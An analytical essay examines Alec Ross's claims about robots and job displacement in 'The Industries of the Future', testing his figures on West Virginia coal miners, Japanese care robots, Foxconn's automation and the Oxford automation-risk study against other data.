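# Alec Ross on robots, artificial intelligence and job displacement in "The Industries of the Future"

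## The book, its author and the automation debate before 2016

*The Industries of the Future* (2016), by Alec Ross, describes the technologies he expected to reshape economies over the following twenty years. Ross, an American technology-policy adviser, had worked for Hillary Clinton at the State Department. In the first chapter, "Here Come the Robots", he argues that robots and machine learning will take service and office jobs that earlier automation had spared, and that societies that do not prepare will face unrest. Earlier machines mostly replaced people in dangerous, dirty or dreary work, but Ross thinks the next ones will do work that requires dexterity, a grasp of context and human judgment.

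Displacement is the loss of a worker's job to a machine, whether or not the worker finds another job or total employment falls. In machine learning, a computer improves at a task by learning from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. This matters to Ross's case because it lets computers do cognitive work, which consists mainly of handling information and making judgments. Reviewing contracts is an example: nobody can write down every rule a lawyer uses to spot a bad clause, but a computer can learn to spot one from many examples.

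Ross grew up in Charleston, West Virginia. He spent eight years helping to run a technology nonprofit he had co-founded, coordinated technology and media policy for Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, and served from 2009 to 2013 as Clinton's senior adviser for innovation, a post she created for him. He says he spent 1,435 days in the job and traveled more than half a million miles, and his publisher says he visited forty-one countries. The book draws on those trips and on conversations with founders, officials and researchers. Its six chapters cover robots, the life sciences, digital money, cyberweapons, data and the geography of future markets, and its conclusion discusses raising children for the economy he describes.

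### The West Virginia model

Ross begins his argument about robots with a summer job he had in 1991, after his first year of college. He worked the midnight shift at the Charleston Civic Center, mopping up after country music concerts. Most of the other men on the crew were in their forties and fifties. By Ross's account, a machine had replaced the coal-mining job they could once have had, and the factory job they might have had instead had moved to Mexico or India, so cleaning was one of the only options they had left.

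Ross generalizes from the crew to the world. He writes that the last wave of innovation and globalization rewarded investors, entrepreneurs and skilled workers close to the new markets, and that it lifted more than a billion people in developing countries into the middle class because their cheap labor became an advantage once their economies opened up. By his figures, the poverty rate fell from 60 to 22 percent in India and from 84 to 13 percent in China between 1982 and 2012. The losers, he says, were people in expensive labor markets such as the United States and Europe whose skills fell behind. He expects what he calls the next wave to bring frontier economies into the mainstream, but also to put pressure on middle classes across the globe and threaten many people with a return to poverty.

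This model runs two different mechanisms together. When a chemical company moved a plant from Charleston to India, somebody in India got a job. When a machine replaced a miner, no miner anywhere got one. Nearly all the good news in Ross's last wave comes from the first mechanism, and a wave of robots would work mainly through the second. So the history supports his worry about middle classes better than it supports his hopes for poor countries, whose advantage was cheap labor, the very thing a cheap robot competes with. (Ross sees this himself when he writes about Foxconn, the Taiwanese maker of iPhones.)

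Ross (2017) did not keep this distinction when he retold the story in *Your Next Co-Worker May Be a Robot*. He left out Mexico and India and wrote that automated labor had taken over the men's jobs in both the mines and the factories. The book's version is more careful, and in it the janitors are only partly an example of displacement by automation.

The dates also don't quite fit Ross's account. Charleston lost 40 percent of its population between 1960 and 1990, before the World Wide Web opened to the public and before India began its economic reforms. Ross says globalization "accelerated further" in the early 1990s, which allows for an earlier start, but the men he mopped with were already losing out before most of the events he lists as the last wave.

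### Counting the miners

Ross writes that West Virginia had 51,777 mine workers in 1908 and 20,076 when he wrote the book, with similar coal output. This 61 percent fall over roughly a century looks like a slow, steady replacement of workers by machines.

The federal report *History of Immigration to the Coal Fields of West Virginia* (1911) shows that Ross's baseline year, 1908, came in the middle of a boom, although it was one of only two years in twenty-seven when output fell. Employment kept rising afterwards, to nearly 90,000 mine workers by 1917, according to *The Miners*, an entry in e-WV, the state's online encyclopedia. It peaked at 130,457 in 1940, according to *Mining in West Virginia*, by the state's Office of Miners' Health Safety and Training. The drop from that peak to 20,076 is 85 percent, or about 110,000 jobs, compared with about 32,000 from Ross's baseline.

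His starting year therefore makes the loss look much smaller than it was, which understates his own case that machines destroy jobs. The phrase "similar output" probably errs in the same direction. Production was 10.7 million tons in 1893 and 89.4 million in 1917, and steady growth would put 1908 at around 40 million. Tate (2022) reports in *West Virginia Coal Mine Jobs In 2021 Were Fewest Since 1890* that the 72 million tons produced in 2020 were the lowest since 1915, so the mines must have produced more than that in whichever recent year Ross had in mind. If the estimate for 1908 is about right, each worker in that recent year was digging at least four times as much coal as in 1908, whereas Ross's figures imply only two and a half times as much.

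*The Impact of the Mechanization of the Coal Mining Industry* (Price, 2008), a history of the West Virginia coalfields, offered a better comparison. It gives employment and output across the second half of the century, when mechanization had most of its effect.

| Year | Mine workers | Coal output, million tons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | nearly 90,000 | 89.4 | e-WV |
| 1950 | 119,568 | about 150 (implied by the later fall) | Price |
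| 1997 | 18,165 | over 181, the state record | Price |
| 2021 | just under 12,000 | about 90 | Tate |

Between 1950 and 1997, output rose by about a fifth while the workforce shrank to 15 percent of its former size. Counts of miners differ somewhat (e-WV lists 127,304 in 1950), but no plausible correction would change the overall trend.

For more than thirty years after 1908, demand for coal grew fast enough that the mines kept hiring. In January 1951 John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, signed a contract with the coal operators that raised base pay by $1.60 a day. According to Price, the union agreed in return to stop opposing mechanization, though the published agreement didn't mention this. Lewis's biographers, whom Price cites, say he preferred two hundred thousand well-paid miners to five hundred thousand destitute ones and expected the losses to be gradual. But by 1960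 nearly 71,000 West Virginia miners, almost 60 percent of the 1950 workforce, had lost their jobs.

Machines were only part of the cause. Output fell by about 17 percent over the same decade, which would have eliminated some 20,000 jobs even if productivity had not changed. Mechanization and the consolidation of mines must account for the remaining loss of around 50,000.

Men on the midnight shift who were in their forties or fifties in 1991 had turned eighteen between about 1950 and 1969, when mine employment in the state fell from 119,568 to under 42,000. Many of them may never have been miners. The historian John Alexander Williams, quoted by Price, notes that the 1951 deal did nothing for young people coming of age in the coal towns. Gary Anderson, reviewing the book for The Washington Times (2016), described Ross's co-workers as coal miners displaced by automation, but Ross says only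 that they could have had such jobs in earlier years. Counting only people who lost jobs they held as displaced leaves out anyone who arrived too late to be hired.

Coal employment rose and then fell over the century, and it is unclear which period is the better guide for Ross's forecast. If machines make legal research or bookkeeping much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that employment grows, as it did in the mines up to 1940. If demand levels off instead, employment may fall, as it did in the 1950s. Ross's two data points, 1908 and the present, cannot distinguish these cases because they leave out both the rise and the fall.

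### The debate Ross joined

The effect of automation on jobs was already widely debated by 2016. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had published *Race Against the Machine* in 2011. They argued that digital innovation raises productivity, cuts prices (sometimes to zero) and makes the economy richer, but can still leave the median worker worse off. The Future Skills Centre, a Canadian research body, summarizes their argument this way: workers have less to offer employers once computers master their skills, so their wages and prospects shrink, and technology advances faster than skills and institutions adapt. Their follow-up, *The Second Machine Age* (2014), looked for ways to combine computing power with human ingenuity. Prospect, the British magazine, called it "hotly debated", and an Oxford estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were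 at high risk of automation kept the debate going.

Ross's diagnosis is close to theirs. He too sees the losers as people whose skills could not keep up with the pace of change. But he also considers geography, and is at least as interested in which countries will gain as in which workers will. He is more hopeful than they are on this point, because he thinks poorer countries might jump ahead in robotics without first building an advanced industrial base, much as parts of Africa got mobile phones without ever laying landlines. The analogy is loose, because a farmer can use a mobile phone with no factory nearby, while many robots are useful chiefly to people who already have a factory, a warehouse or a hospital to put them in.

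Martin Ford, an American futurist, took a much bleaker view in 2015. His *Rise of the Robots* opens with a machine that moves boxes faster than a person, who can move about one every six seconds at best. The robot can see, judge space and handle objects well enough to compete for the fairly routine manual jobs that people still held. Ford argued that software also threatened the jobs of paralegals, journalists and even programmers. Ross agrees with nearly all of Ford's argument up to this point. He warns in his introduction that a computer that speeds up the analysis of legal documents can also reduce the number of lawyers.

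Ford and Ross disagree about what will happen to displaced workers. Ford held that new industries would rarely, if ever, employ large numbers, and that more education would not rescue everyone, because jobs form a pyramid of skills with little room at the top. He feared mass unemployment and consumers too poor to keep the economy going, and he proposed a guaranteed basic income. Ross thinks robots can benefit people by freeing them for more productive work, provided that societies adapt their workforces and economies in time. He wants schools to prepare people for the fields where jobs will grow, which can help on a large scale only if Ford is wrong about how little room there is in skilled work.

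Ross offers less evidence on that point than his argument needs. His example of the good jobs that robotics could bring is the Internet equipment business, where Cisco and Juniper, two Silicon Valley winners of the Internet boom, together had 85,000 employees and a market value of $154 billion. By Ross's own account, Union Carbide, the chemical company that once dominated Charleston, employed roughly that many people on its own at its height. Ross was franker in an interview with Mind Tools, a training company, where he called it an open question whether there would be enough new jobs to make up for those lost.

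Ford's views have since moved further from Ross's. Ford writes in *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, an excerpt from the 2026 edition of his book, that these technologies will displace human labor until "a new social contract and economic paradigm will become inevitable".

### Ross as a guide to technology

Ross's credibility as a witness depends on what he saw and whom he met, and his sharpest critic, Evgeny Morozov, had doubts about both well before the book. In *The 20th Century Roots of 21st Century Statecraft*, Morozov, a writer from Belarus known for attacking optimism about the Internet, compared the State Department's digital diplomacy with older precedents and asked what was new about it. In 2016 he devoted an entire essay in the magazine *The Baffler* to Ross's career, titled "They Made Him a Moron".

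An episode from Ross's government years gives the skeptics firmer evidence than a title does. A review of Morozov's book *The Net Delusion* in The American Interest (2012) recounts an official trip to Syria that Ross led with a colleague, Jared Cohen. Between meetings with President Bashar al-Assad and other officials, the two men used Twitter to present what the reviewer called "a sunny view of the country", apparently oblivious to the regime's conduct. The tweets suggest that Ross was inclined to pass on what his hosts wanted him to see, and much of his book consists of what hosts showed him. Still, courtesy is part of the job on a diplomatic visit, and a few tweets do not prove that he is a poor judge of robots.

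In the chapter on robots, Ross describes a demonstration by Demis Hassabis, a founder of the London artificial intelligence company DeepMind, of a program playing old Atari video games. Ross wrote that Hassabis had "taught computers how to think in much the way that humans do". The program was an advance in machine learning because it learned to play by trial and error from the screen images and the score, without anyone programming the rules of each game. But it had to learn every game separately and needed far more practice than a person does. Ross reported the achievement correctly but exaggerated its significance, at a point where his argument depends on machines being close to human judgment.

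## Care robots in Japan and factory robots in China

Ross's chapter on robots begins in Japan, with the line "Welcome your new job takers and caregivers." When he wrote, a quarter of Japan's people were 65 or older, and he expected the share to reach 39 percent by 2050. Families had too few grandchildren to look after the old, Japan granted only 50,000 work visas a year, and care workers kept quitting because the pay was low and lifting patients injured them. According to Ross, the health ministry predicted a need for 4 million eldercare nurses by 2025, but the country had 1.49 million. He concluded that robots would have to make up the shortage.

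### The missing care workers

Ross's figures imply a shortage of 2.5 million eldercare nurses. Official projections from those years put the shortage much lower, at about 380,000 care workers by 2025, according to Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) in *Robots and labor in the service sector*. More recent projections put it at 570,000 by 2040. The ministry's estimates of the total number of care workers needed are also lower than Ross's. In 2015 it estimated that Japan would need 2.53 million in 2025, and in 2024 it estimated 2.72 million for 2040. Including nurses, as Ross may have meant to do by writing "eldercare nurses", would raise the 2025 figure only to about 3 million, based on the average of 42 care workers and 8 nurses in the nursing homes Eggleston and colleagues studied.

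Ross wrote that the math would not work "unless something drastic changes", and the situation has changed to some extent. Japan opened a new visa route that covers care work in 2019, and by 2022 it had about 2.15 million care workers. People have therefore filled far more of the gap than Ross expected, though care employers still make about twice as many job offers per applicant as the average Japanese employer. Low pay is part of the reason. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 63 yen more than the average minimum wage, and the government fixes the prices that nursing homes charge.

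All this makes Japan an odd opening for a chapter about lost jobs. A robot that lifts patients in a home that cannot find staff is filling a vacancy, and displaces nobody. (It could still cost care workers a raise, since a long shortage would normally push wages up.)

### The machines and the culture

Most of the care robots Ross described were prototypes. Toyota's Robina, a "female" robot 1.2 meters tall with a metallic skirt, worked as a guide in the company's exhibition hall, and Toyota later turned to a plainer machine with one arm and wheels. Honda's ASIMO, which Ross credited with helping patients out of bed, never became a commercial carer and gave its last regular public shows in 2022. RIBA, a smiling robot bear that could lift a person weighing up to 175 pounds, and its 2015 successor both remained research projects. Only PARO, a furry robot seal that doesn't have to walk, lift or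 fetch anything, became a product that care homes could buy, for $6,000 by Ross's figure.

Japan led in humanoid robots at first but failed to turn them into major commercial products (Fortune, 2026). Chinese newcomers have since adapted the technology for cheaper mass production. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review still lists eldercare as one area where future robots "may be useful".

Ross also expected Japan to lead because of Shinto, which he says 80 percent of Japanese practice. Shinto includes the belief that objects have spirits, so he thought Japanese people would accept a robot as a companion where Westerners would see a soulless machine. The government seems to have been less sure, since its 2015 Robot Strategy set a goal of raising the share of people who wanted to use robots in care from 60 to 80 percent. Subsidies also mattered a good deal, and they help explain differences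 within Japan that Shinto can't. Eggleston and colleagues found that one more planned subsidy per nursing home in a prefecture raised the chance that a home there had a robot by about 43 percentage points.

The strongest objection in this part of the chapter comes from Sherry Turkle, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies how people relate to machines. Ross quotes her argument that the old are supposed to talk and the young are supposed to listen, and a robot that listens instead excuses the young from doing so. Ross calls such doubts valid, then answers that the technology keeps advancing, that Japan will probably settle the question, and that there are too few caretakers anyway. These are reasons to expect that people will use the robots, but they don't address Turkle's question of what using them would do to people.

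### What happened in the nursing homes

Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. Of these, 26 percent had some kind of robot, compared with 17.6 percent of homes a year earlier. The researchers write that care robots are now "relatively common" in Japan. Few of the machines resembled the ones Ross describes. Monitoring systems, which alert staff when a resident falls or gets out of bed, were in 14.9 percent of homes. Lifting aids, some worn by the care worker, were in 7.7 percent. Another 5.3 percent had machines that help residents move, bathe or use the toilet, and only 2.8 percent had the communication robots that would worry Turkle.

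Comparing nursing homes with and without robots could mislead, because a home may buy robots when it can't hire. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a home gets a robot but shouldn't affect its staffing in any other way. They chose the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidize per nursing home. They estimated that robots raised the number of care workers by 28 percent, nurses by 39 percent and total staff by 26 percent. The whole increase came from non-regular staff, who are often part-time. Homes with robots were also about 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping workers.

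These effects look implausibly large. The average home has 80 staff, so a 26 percent increase is about 20 extra people, after buying robots with a subsidy that was typically no more than about $1,000 each. The homes were nearly full and their revenue did not grow measurably, so it's hard to see how they would have paid the new workers. The simple comparison gives increases of only 4 to 7 percent. Eggleston and colleagues themselves suggest that homes may have split full-time jobs into part-time ones, which would raise the staff count because the survey counted people, not hours. The study is decent evidence that robots didn't reduce the number of staff, but much weaker evidence that they increased it.

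*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), a companion study with data from 2020 to 2022, also found higher employment and better retention in homes that adopted robots. Residents there had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. But there were more falls in homes that used mobility robots, perhaps because frail people tried to do more with an unfamiliar machine. These findings are correlations, as the study did not use the subsidy method.

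The anthropologist James Wright found that robots made extra work for care staff. For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he did fieldwork in a care home that was trying out a lifting machine called Hug, a robotic seal called PARO and a humanoid called Pepper. Staff soon gave up on Hug because wheeling it from room to room took too long. They had to watch over residents who were using PARO, and when Pepper led exercises, a care worker stood beside it doing the movements so that residents would follow. Wright's account can be reconciled with the survey, because a bed sensor requires far less work from staff than any of these three machines, and a home that reports having a robot may not be using it.

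### Why Ross thought robots had become more capable

Ross credits two developments, advances in modeling "belief space" and the connection of robots to the cloud. Belief space is the set of probability distributions a robot can hold over the possible states of its surroundings. Suppose a robot starts with the belief that a cup is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a table, and its sensor reports the correct side 80 percent of the time. If the sensor reports "left", the probability of left rises to 80 percent. If a second, independent reading agrees, the robot compares the chance that both readings are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) with the chance that both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The probability of left is then 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 percent. If the second reading disagrees, the probability returns to 50 percent.

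The robot can use these numbers to choose what to do. Reaching after one reading fails one time in five, so a second reading is worth the delay if knocking over the cup would do serious damage. The readings need to be independent, because the second adds no information if the same shadow misleads the sensor both times. The mathematics dates from the 1960s, but the number of possibilities has always made it difficult to use. Ten objects that could each be in any of ten places have ten billion possible arrangements, and a full belief assigns a probability to every one.

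The Google researcher James Kuffner coined the term "cloud robotics" in 2010 for connecting robots to shared remote computers so that each can use the others' data and experience. If one robot fails to grasp a wet glass, it can upload the attempt, and the next robot need not repeat it. Ross thought this pooled experience had finally made belief space practical and had already led to breakthroughs in grasping.

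Ross was closer to right about robots pooling their data. Engineers now commonly train a large neural network on text and images, then on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering. The network turns camera images and a plain instruction into movements. Engineers don't have to list the places where the cup might be, and whatever the network has learned about uncertainty is implicit in its weights. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project combined more than a million recorded robot movements from 22 kinds of robot. This is close to Ross's idea, except that the sharing happens mainly during training, not while the robots work.

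Google DeepMind announced a model of this general kind in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. That is impressive for a humanoid, but at one part a minute it would fail about once every 25 minutes.

### Foxconn's million robots

Ross's main example of robots competing with cheap labor is Foxconn, whose employees he calls "the coal miners of today's economy". In 2011 its chairman, Terry Gou, announced a plan to add 1 million robots within three years to a workforce of about 1 million people. Ross writes that Foxconn had 10,000 robots by the end of 2011, one for every 120 workers, and that by the end of 2012 the number "had jumped to 300,000, or one for every four workers".

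This jump never happened. Rock (2011), writing for the labor-rights group China Labor Watch days after Gou's speech, gave the same numbers and ratios, but 300,000 was the number expected for the following year. The book reports that forecast as fact. Foxconn had confirmed parts of the speech but declined to give its automation target, according to domain-b's *Foxconn to deploy over 1 million robots* (2011). In October 2012, Tobe (2012), in *First sighting of FoxBots in China*, put the real number at about 30,000. The robotics professor Ilian Bonev thought Foxconn had managed only 15,000 to 30,000 that year, according to Tobe (2013) in *Foxconn Foxbot Update*.

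Ross could have caught the mistake by checking it against another figure in his book. He says that Japan led the world with 310,000 industrial robots, so a single company would have nearly matched the leading country. It would also have owned more robots than all of China, which had 182,300 according to Brookings (2017). Even 10,000 robots were news in July 2014, when Huddleston (2014) reported that Gou expected to use about that many on the iPhone 6.

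Foxconn did automate, but more slowly. In 2016 a local official told the *South China Morning Post* that robots had helped cut the workforce at its Kunshan factory from 110,000 to 50,000, the kind of displacement Ross had in mind. Foxconn's total workforce also fell, from roughly 1.3 million in 2012 to well under a million by the early 2020s, though orders and the location of production also affect the total.

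Of the jobs Gou's robots were supposed to take over (painting, welding and basic assembly), assembly has been the slowest to automate. In June 2026 his successor as chairman, Young Liu, described three levels of robot use in factories, and the assembly of complete systems still needed a technical breakthrough, according to DIGITIMES's *劉揚偉談工廠機器人應用三層次 系統組裝待技術突破* (2026). Tu (2026) reports in *Foxconn expands AI deployment with smart manufacturing across sites worldwide* that Foxconn has had early results from AI in injection molding, metal machining, mounting components on circuit boards and production scheduling. Liao (2026) noted in *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype* that the company focused on industrial and medical robots instead of humanoids at its technology day that autumn.

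### When a robot pays for itself

Ross explains Gou's choice by comparing capital expenditure (capex), paid up front for equipment, with operating expenditure (opex), paid continually for wages and running costs. The cost of workers is nearly all opex and the cost of robots nearly all capex, so employers switch to robots as robots get cheaper and wages rise.

By Ross's figures, a Foxconn robot cost $25,000, about three times a worker's annual salary, which makes the salary about $8,300. A robot that replaces one worker would therefore pay for itself in about three years. The Taiwanese firm Delta was planning to sell a similar machine for $10,000, which would pay for itself in about 1.2 years. The last three rows below add illustrative assumptions to show how much these payback times depend on factors Ross leaves out.

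| Case | Years to pay back |
|---|---|
| $25,000 robot replaces one worker | 3.0 |
| $10,000 robot replaces one worker | 1.2 |
| $25,000 robot covers two shifts, replacing two workers | 1.5 |
| $25,000 robot replaces one worker, bought with a loan at 10 percent | 3.7 |
| $25,000 robot with $25,000 of installation and $2,500 a year of maintenance replaces one worker | 8.6 |

Retooling could be worse than any of these for a phone maker. If the product changes every year, the factory may have to reprogram the robot and refit its grippers several times before it has paid for itself, while a worker needs only new instructions. Ren C. Luo, a robotics expert at National Taiwan University, pointed at the time to the cost of expertise. In NTU-iCeiRA's *The Road to Million Army of Robots*, he estimated that an industrial robot needs at least ten engineers, from design to maintenance, so a million robots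 would need ten million. That multiplication is silly, since an engineer can work on many robots, but he was right that a robot's price leaves out a lot of wages. Ross is right about the direction of change, but his argument doesn't establish when the switch will come.

### Which countries gained

Ross expected countries that make and export robots, such as Japan, South Korea and Germany, to do best, and countries that had relied on cheap factory labor, above all China, to face the highest risk. The table compares the robot stocks of his time with recent figures from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. Installation figures come from its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and figures for density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, come from its *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*.

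| Country | Robots in use, from Brookings | Robots installed in 2025 | Density in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 306,700 | 36,219 | 446 |
| United States | 237,400 (all North America) | almost 38,500 | 307 |
| China | 182,300 | 354,000 | 166 |
| South Korea | 175,600 | 30,000 | 1,220 |
| Germany | 175,200 | fewer than 25,000 | 449 |

In 2025 alone, China installed more robots than Japan had in total when Ross was writing. Chinese factories had 2,027,000 robots by 2024, about four and a half times Japan's stock, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). China also makes robots, and domestic suppliers accounted for 55 percent of its installations in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). By Ross's own test, China has therefore moved toward the group he thought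 best placed.

Chinese factory workers may still lose their jobs even if China succeeds in the robot industry. China has one robot for about every 60 manufacturing workers, compared with one for every eight in South Korea, which suggests that China could automate much further. Ross's figure for Foxconn, one robot for every four workers, would be twice the South Korean level. But China is also aging, and the federation expects labor shortages to keep driving demand for robots there, so some of them will fill vacancies, as in Japan.

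The densities don't fit Ross's cultural theory very well either. He thought East Asia would move ahead faster because it lacked the West's fear of its own creations, yet Germany's robot density is about the same as Japan's and far higher than China's. The number of factory robots is a poor measure of whether people want robot companions, but Ross applied the theory to the whole Asian robotics industry.

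Stephen Cave, reviewing the book in the *Financial Times* in January 2016, complained that Ross concentrated on industries that already had plenty of attention and investment, and objected that "rarely can the future be predicted by extending current trajectories". This objection is fair about the Japanese care robots, which Ross expected to move from impressive demonstrations into people's homes, but it doesn't explain his mistake about China. Ross reported that Chinese robot sales had grown by 25 percent a year since 2005. At that rate, sales would grow about ninefold in a decade, and China's stock of robots grew about elevenfold between the Brookings count and 2024. Sales and stocks are different measures, but anyone who had extended the sales trend would have forecast China's lead.

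## Service and office jobs that Ross thought machines would take

In a March 2016 talk at the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, Ross said that robots combined with artificial intelligence could displace cognitive and non-routine labor as well as manual and routine labor. His office examples are more modest. He told TechRepublic, in *6 ways the robot revolution will transform the future of work* (2016), that machines would next replace lower-level white-collar workers, whose jobs involve some thinking and a lot of repetition. Drivers and waiters do most of the harder, non-routine work on his list.

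### Drivers, waiters and anesthesiologists

Ross counts 2.5 million Americans who drive trucks, taxis or buses for a living, and he considers all of them at risk of losing their jobs to self-driving cars. His main argument for the cars is safety. People crash because they are distracted, drowsy or drunk, or because they make mistakes, and about 1.3 million die on the world's roads each year. (At the Carnegie Council he gave the figure as 3 million.) Bad weather, detours and police officers directing traffic were still unsolved problems. He also thought people would be far less forgiving of software than of human drivers, so a driverless system would have to be nearly perfect before it could spread.

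Ross was right to expect driverless cars to start slowly. Google's project became the company Waymo, which by early 2026 was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, by its own count. If a full-time taxi driver completes 100 rides a week, that equals the work of about 4,000 drivers. He had imagined driverless taxis making Uber's 162,037 active drivers obsolete, but Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and had about 9 million drivers and couriers worldwide by 2025. Freight is further behind, and the trucking company Aurora began running trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston only in 2025.

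Ross also thought robots could replace many of America's 2.3 million waiters. His example was Hajime, a Bangkok restaurant where robots took orders, served food and cleared tables. But most restaurants have little reason to arrange their menu, tables and kitchen around a robot, as a novelty restaurant can.

Ross described SEDASYS, a Johnson & Johnson hospital machine that sedated patients during colonoscopies. It cost $150 per procedure, while an anesthesiologist added $600 to $2,000. Ross wrote that the machine would aid anesthesiologists, not eliminate them, because one doctor could monitor ten procedures at once. But if the number of procedures stayed the same, nine of the ten doctors would have nothing to do. He was more direct in an interview for Mic's *How Not to Get Left Behind When Robots Come for Our Jobs*, where he supposed that one doctor would monitor five surgeries and said the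 other four doctors had been "displaced, somehow".

In March 2016, a month after the book appeared, Johnson & Johnson said it would stop selling SEDASYS, its sedation machine, because of poor sales. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the machine only for fairly healthy adults under light sedation. It had also required hospitals to keep an anesthesia professional available, which took away much of the saving. Anesthesiologists had lobbied against the machine too.

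### Paralegals and lawyers

Ross's legal examples come from his own family. His mother was a paralegal at a West Virginia courthouse, where she searched 15-pound books for old cases and real estate closings. As a teenager, he thought a computer should be able to do this, and she told him that if that happened, she wouldn't have a job. Ross writes that computers now do most of that work. His father was still practicing law at 77 from a storefront office. Ross didn't expect machines to argue cases before a judge and jury, but he thought lawyers would lose the work of drafting and reviewing contracts, or preparing the papers for the sale of a house, in all but the largest and most complex transactions.

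Ross told Mic that elite lawyers would be fine and that the future would be "a terrible time to be mediocre". This prediction is more specific than the book's because it concerns who within a profession will lose. The payroll studies below provide mixed evidence on it.

### How the Oxford study worked

For the economy as a whole, Ross relies on *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. They estimated automation risk, meaning whether machines could technically do an occupation's work, not whether its jobs would disappear.

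They began with O*NET, a US Labor Department database of what people do in each occupation, and matched it to 702 occupations with 138 million workers. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the task descriptions for 70 of these occupations, choosing only ones they felt confident about. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Paralegals, taxi drivers and cashiers got a 1, while lawyers, surgeons and waiters got a 0.

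To extend these judgments to the other 632 occupations, they took nine O*NET ratings of abilities and conditions that machines found difficult. Three concerned perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces). Two concerned creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concerned social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to label new ones. It computes a score *f* from the nine ratings and converts the score into a probability:

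P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a score of 2.75 gives 94 percent. Occupations with similar ratings get similar scores, so a job that resembles several jobs labeled 1 gets a high probability. Frey and Osborne called the risk high above 70 percent and low below 30 percent. By those cutoffs, 47 percent of American workers were in high-risk occupations, 19 percent in medium-risk ones and 33 percent in low-risk ones.

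They trained the classifier on half of the labeled occupations and tested it on the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labeled 1 and one labeled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the experts were consistent, but not that they were right, because the test compares the classifier only with their own opinions. Some of the results are odd. The classifier put waiters at 94 percent, although the experts had confidently labeled them 0, and waiters account for between one and two of the 47 percentage points. It put travel agents at only 10 percent, yet Ross lists them among the workers whom technology had already largely replaced.

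### What Ross made of it

Ross writes that "over half" of US jobs could be at risk in the next two decades, and that 47 percent are at high risk of "robot takeover". The first figure is right only if it includes jobs at medium risk, which bring the total to 66 percent. His time limit is also firmer than the one in the original study, where Frey and Osborne wrote of "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". A reader of Ross would reasonably take "takeover" to mean that the jobs will go, but Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They had left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, any of which could keep a person in a job that a machine could do.

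The table compares their estimates for four occupations on Ross's list with job counts from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook*.

| Occupation | Experts' label | Automation risk | US jobs, 2014 | US jobs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 1 | 94% | 280,000 | 376,000 |
| Waiters | 0 | 94% | 2.5 million | 2.3 million |
| Heavy truck drivers | none | 79% | 1.8 million | 2.2 million |
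| Lawyers | 0 | 3.5% | 779,000 | 865,000 |

Total US employment grew by about 13 percent over the decade. The number of paralegals grew well over twice as fast, and the number of lawyers a little more slowly. Only the number of waiters fell, and the pandemic and the growth of takeout are more likely causes than robots. These figures don't refute Frey and Osborne's estimates, because ten years is the short end of the period they considered and today's most capable AI systems arrived after 2024. But anyone who had used the estimates to choose a career in 2014 would have avoided paralegal work just before a decade of rapid job growth.

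Ross writes that ATMs largely replaced bank tellers, but the history of this precedent might have made him more cautious. The economist James Bessen (2015) found in *Toil and Technology* that the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. However, branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 percent more of them in cities, which made up for nearly all of the loss. Teller jobs declined later, as customers moved to banking online.

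Ross writes that the workers in the greatest peril are the 60 percent of Americans whose main job is to aggregate and apply information. He names no source for the figure in the chapter, and its origin is unclear. The category resembles an older definition by the economist Charles Jonscher, who counted as an information worker anyone whose primary activity is handling and processing information, from clerks to managers. A group that broad can't be the one most at risk by the Oxford estimates, which put only 47 percent of workers in the high-risk band. Many of those were cooks, cashiers and drivers, while chief executives had a risk of 1.5 percent and computer systems analysts less than 1 percent. Still, Ross was partly right about the kind of work at risk, because language models turned out to be best at handling information.

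### Tasks and whole jobs

A much lower estimate appeared four months after Ross's book. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, argued that machines take over tasks, not whole occupations. Two bookkeepers may have the same title even though one spends half the day talking to clients. The researchers therefore used an international survey in which workers reported their tasks. They estimated how the tasks of American workers were related to Frey and Osborne's scores, and used the result to compute a separate score for each worker. Only 9 percent of US jobs scored above 70 percent. The average across 21 countries was also 9 percent, with 6 percent in South Korea and 12 percent in Austria. Many people in supposedly high-risk occupations did tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face.

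The two studies are closer than their estimates of 47 and 9 percent make them look. Both count jobs with a risk above 70 percent, so a job whose risk falls from 75 to 65 percent drops out of the total even though little about it has changed. Arntz and colleagues built the lower estimate on Frey and Osborne's scores, so it also depends on the 70 hand labels behind those scores.

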